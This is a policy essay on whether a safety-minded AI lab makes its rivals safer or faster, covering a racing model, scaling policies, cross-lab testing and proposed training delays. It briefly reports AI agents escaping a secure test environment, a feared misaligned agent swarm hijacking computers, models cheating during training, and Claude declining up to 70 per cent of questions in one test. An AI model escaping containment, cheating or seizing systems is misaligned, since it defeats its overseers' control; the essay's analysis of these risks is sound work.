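The ranking of the three leading labs by safety capacity is uncertain. OpenAI has the smallest safety research team by McAleese's count but the largest safety staff by Olson's. DeepMind's 30 or 40 safety researchers seem few given how many Google products use Gemini, but Google has other staff who work on security and abuse. Anthropic has the most researchers by McAleese's count and serves fewer consumers than OpenAI or Google, so it probably has the most capacity relative to what it deploys. Safe Superintelligence cannot be compared on this basis if it still has no product on sale.

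### What companies could disclose

Each company could settle most of the disagreement by publishing a yearly count of the people working in each of six categories: alignment and interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, monitoring, security, and content policy. Part-time work would count as a fraction of a person. McAleese and Olson would both have been right if OpenAI reported 15 people in the first category and 185 in the others.

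The table should also give the share of computing power that each group used over the year. A single day's figure could mislead, since a company could assign its chips to safety research between two large training runs. A third column could give the number of people with access to unreleased models, and a note could name the person in each group, if any, who can delay a release. Companies already have most of this information in their payroll and computing records, and a competitor could not learn from it how to build a better model.

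Companies would be tempted to relabel jobs. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably could appear as a safety specialist in the table and as a product engineer everywhere else. An outside evaluator could check for this by interviewing a random sample of people in each category about what they did in the previous month. METR could start with Anthropic, which has promised it the necessary access.

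## Whether a safety-minded competitor makes its rivals safer or faster

A company with the best safety staff in the industry can still make the world more dangerous if its presence leads its rivals to hurry. Some of Anthropic's critics think this has happened. Amodei thinks rivals have copied Anthropic's precautions, and that the risk from AI is lower than it would be without the company. Both could be partly right, so the dispute is about which effect is larger.

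### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, sets out a simple model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

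A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain ε*se*/μ. In return it accepts a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n* if there are *n* teams. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

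*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

When μ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take no risks, but three teams run a 33 per cent chance of disaster.

In the formula, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a third team leaves the risk unchanged only if enmity falls by a third, and a fourth team only if enmity falls by a quarter. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging to reduce enmity. Anthropic began with a quarrel, so it may well have increased enmity. The merger that OpenAI's directors discussed with Anthropic in November 2023 would have removed a team.

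Frontier labs learn a lot about one another from released models, so they are probably closer to the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. The runner-up can then win by cutting its safety far enough below the leader's to make up for the capability gap, Δ. It has no reason to do so if the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the leader chooses that level. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. This supports Andreas Kirsch's argument that one well-governed lab in front is safer than an even race.

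Each new team tends to narrow the lead. The average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), so a third team shrinks it from μ/3 to μ/4. A breakaway lab may narrow it further, because it takes capability away from an existing team. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.5, which allows a safety level of 0.4. If some of the leader's researchers leave to found a lab at 0.65 and the leader drops to 0.75, the safety level falls to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently, so they do not consider this case, but it resembles Anthropic's founding, since OpenAI was ahead in language models when Amodei's group left.

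More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, where skill matters far more than cutting corners, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.9 per cent. When μ is 1, however, a third team raises the chance from 56 to 62.5 per cent.

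Economists have since built more detailed models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms have more trouble keeping to a careful pace when their capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about secrecy: in their model, everyone is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. The results probably differ because the firms have different aims. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to rush, but a firm that has agreed to slow down needs to see whether the other firm is slowing down too.

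### What the racing model leaves out

Every team in Armstrong's model has the same preferences, so a "careful" entrant is just one more competitor. A team that insisted on complete safety would seldom win. Against rivals at a safety level of one half, it would need a capability lead of more than half a point.

The model also assumes that teams never learn from one another. Suppose the newcomer publishes research that halves the speed a team loses by taking precautions. A team's score is then *c* − *s*/2, each cut in safety gains half as much speed, and the formula becomes *s* = 2μ/(*en*). With μ and *e* at 1, the arrival of a third team that does this lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to 33. To offset the risk it adds by joining, the newcomer has to reduce the speed lost to precautions by a third. In this simple model, Anthropic's defenders would have to show that its published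 research has done this for its rivals, and nobody has measured whether it has.

Researchers who move between labs could make rivals safer or faster. A safety specialist may make precautions easier for the new employer to adopt, while a capabilities researcher may help it catch up with the leading lab.

A team may also want to win because it thinks its rivals are careless. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of someone who expects an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if their own company hurries, and 60 per cent if another company does. That person should not stop alone. In the racing model, valuing a rival's victory at three-quarters of one's own is an enmity of 0.25, even without ill will. But people at every lab can believe that their own lab is the safer one.

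In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A careful lab in the lead could therefore encourage its rivals to be careful too, but it could also push them to take risks to catch up. The players had much less at stake than the head of an AI company, so the experiment is only a rough guide.

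### How one policy spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to adding stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if, for example, a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks also tied safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities.

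In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) takes credit for encouraging these frameworks, which it says came "within a few months". OpenAI's followed after about three months and DeepMind's after about eight. The order fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, but others were also pushing the companies to publish such policies. The organisation now called METR had helped to develop the idea. The British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and DeepMind's framework appeared days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to write one. Anthropic probably gave the others a model to copy and made it awkward not to have a framework. Without it, governments might still have got similar documents, though perhaps later and with less detail.

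Amodei says that recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that candidates need to show they would fit in at Anthropic, and may name a practice for that reason. Rivals would then get a false idea of what researchers care about.

Safeguards in use are better evidence than published documents. Anthropic's policy led it to build classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter set of protections in May 2025. OpenAI applied its own stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent two months later, and Anthropic says some companies have built similar classifiers. Companies that adopt these filters make a sacrifice, because the filters can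 annoy legitimate users and use computing power, though Anthropic describes the costs to its own business as reasonable. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards at that level of ability, so OpenAI may have been following its own rules rather than Anthropic's lead.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice also call on frontier developers to have frameworks for catastrophic risk. This is probably the most durable effect of the 2023 policy, because a developer cannot drop a legal requirement when competition intensifies.

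### How the policies weakened

AI labs have adopted similar exceptions to their safety commitments, as well as similar commitments. The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, in October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a similar option, on conditions that included announcing the change publicly. DeepMind's February 2025 policy said that one company's precautions do much less for society if the others don't take them. Each statement is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that one careless company could lead several careful ones to loosen their rules.

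Some revisions changed what the policies cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025, while DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model to need the stricter protections.

The largest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy removed the requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that requirement from the original policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the third version the policy's most significant update yet.

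Anthropic blamed competition in particular for easing its safety restrictions. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

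Anthropic's own review gives further reasons, some of them good. The company had expected that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies enough that they would act together, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Claude now passes most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND thinks that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

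Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) again argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise to pause before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up. It revised the policy three times in the first twenty-nine months, then issued five versions in the four and a half months to July 2026, so an employee or a rival would find it hard to rely on any particular clause.

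Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. If a good example encourages other companies to make similar commitments, Anthropic's reversal should discourage them. That effect is hard to check, because neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had made an unconditional promise that it could then withdraw.

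The new policy is better than the old one in one respect. Anthropic has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the racing model, teams cut safety because they expect the others to. A promise of this kind would remove that reason if several companies made it and could verify one another's conduct, but that verification does not yet exist.

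### Research that crosses company lines

Safety knowledge can reach a competitor without anyone changing jobs. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of how often models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

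Both companies published some results that favoured the other, which makes the exercise more credible. Neither reported delaying or changing a release because of it. The two were competing hard at the time. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Rivals have also learned from OpenAI, for instance from Baker and Gao's study of how to catch models cheating. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a paper urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. This good practice is spreading, but it did not start at a lab founded on safety.

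A more recent example is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026. Four of its seven authors work at Apollo, and the others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They study why some of a model's traits, including bad ones, become more common during reinforcement learning. Their method, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait spread, so that developers can address the cause of a problem such as cheating, not just its symptoms. According to a note in the paper, the broader judgements about reducing AI risk are those of the Apollo authors alone.

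An outside organisation led that work, and researchers at the two companies could presumably have joined it even if neither company had been founded with a safety mission. Anthropic may have helped by employing more people who want to do such research. But these collaborations mainly show that competitors can share knowledge when it doesn't help a rival win customers.

### Whether Anthropic has made its rivals faster

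The strongest evidence of acceleration concerns a chatbot that Anthropic had not released. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing to launch GPT-4 when rumours spread among its staff that Anthropic was building a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees to release a chatbot based on an older model within weeks, and this became ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so Anthropic may have brought forward the public's first encounter with a good chatbot by about that long.

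The account relies on insiders, and OpenAI may also have been worried about other companies. But if the account is right, Anthropic sped up the race even though it held Claude back in 2022, because OpenAI hurried in response to a rumour. ChatGPT's success then brought a rush of money and talent into the field, which probably mattered more than the three and a half months.

Later releases show how quickly the three companies follow one another.

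| What it is | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy tying safeguards to capability | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Agent that operates a computer | October 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 (limited test) |
| Coding agent run from the command line | February 2025 | April 2025 | June 2025 |

Rivals followed Anthropic's products within two to four months and its safety policy within three to eight. If the rivals' safety policies count as proof that Anthropic's example works, their products also count as signs that it speeds up the field. But the order of release does not show that Anthropic caused either, because OpenAI and Google were already discussing safety policies and working on agents.

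Anthropic had little to do with some of the best-known alarms about rivals. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, and Altman declared one three years later because of Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI and Google would clearly have raced each other without Anthropic, which supports Karnofsky's belief that Anthropic's withdrawal would slow things down only slightly. But it does not refute Zarkesh's complaint that the belief in staying ahead has made cooperation harder.

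The effect on spending is even less clear. Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion. Chip production is limited in any given year, so in the short run some of Anthropic's chips would otherwise have gone to competitors. Over several years, orders of that size help pay for new factories and data centres, which increases total capacity. Anthropic's fast-rising sales have probably also persuaded investors that other AI companies are worth funding. Nobody has separated these effects from the general boom in AI spending.

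Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and draws other companies into both. He thinks the benefits of the second don't outweigh the harm of the first, because even the best practices in the industry are "woefully inadequate". Someone who thinks current precautions are nearly good enough could accept his account of the two races and still conclude that the benefits are greater.

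### The proposals to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei cited the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face as his two reasons for slowing down now. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Besides the access he promised to outside evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

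Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied approvingly on the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

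Apollo Research has announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with OpenAI, which resembles the step Anthropic had committed to. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence also called for such steps across the industry, so a government was again pushing in the same direction as Anthropic. Fortune reported that OpenAI, which had paused training in August, stopped again in late September because its agents had escaped from a secure test environment for a second time. Both pauses were responses to OpenAI's own accidents, and Anthropic's example had no obvious influence on them.

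On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait in this way, initially for 60 to 90 days.

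*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
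| Compulsory 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |

On these figures, delaying training postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay, mainly because Anthropic's research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimates are very uncertain, and the last row generously assumes that the delay applies to every small improvement in a model.

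Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because he is measuring the delay against a company's lead and Lifland is measuring what the rest of the world gains from it. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could lose half its lead, while the rest of the world would gain a few days. Few companies would follow an example on those terms, and the company that set it could not repeat it often without falling behind.

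Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that somebody would expose a fraud that large. The evaluators inside Anthropic should be able to determine whether the delay is real, and this would be a good early test of whether they can publish what they find.

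Lifland also thinks the plan is far too small. In his view, making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and the United States could not slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

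### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July statement in which technology workers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

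The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies restrain one another by private agreement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their evidence of an agreement looks weak, because none of the replies to Amodei named a pace or a date. The suit could still discourage the companies from making a real agreement. Armstrong and colleagues thought that coordination might let teams move away from the dangerous equilibrium together, but the plaintiffs consider that kind of agreement illegal.

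Companies therefore have the most legal freedom to take the least effective measures. Anthropic can delay its own training and wait 14 days without consulting anyone. Limits that could gain months would also require its rivals' agreement, and so probably a waiver or a statute. Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September.

### What each side can explain

People who think Anthropic speeds up the race can easily explain the launch of ChatGPT, the exceptions that companies wrote into their safety policies, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They have more trouble explaining why Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors, let each other test their models for faults in the summer of 2025, or why a leading company would voluntarily accept a six-week delay.

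Amodei's "race to the top" explains the policies, the classifiers and the arrival of evaluators at OpenAI, but not why Anthropic withdrew the promise that would have burdened it most, years after it had supposedly begun raising safety standards across the industry.

The simplest explanation for all of this is that labs adopt each other's precautions only when doing so takes little time or money. That is consistent with the racing model, in which a team skimps only on precautions that slow it down, and with Karnofsky's hope that Anthropic can find safety measures that are easy enough for rivals to copy. If so, one lab's example alone is unlikely to slow the others down much.

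The 14-day wait is a chance to find out whether a safety-minded company makes its rivals safer or faster, since it slows a company down somewhat and no law requires it. Amodei will have much better evidence than he has now that rivals become safer if OpenAI or Google adopts the wait in the next few months, but the critics will have much better evidence for their view if a rival uses Anthropic's six weeks to get ahead.
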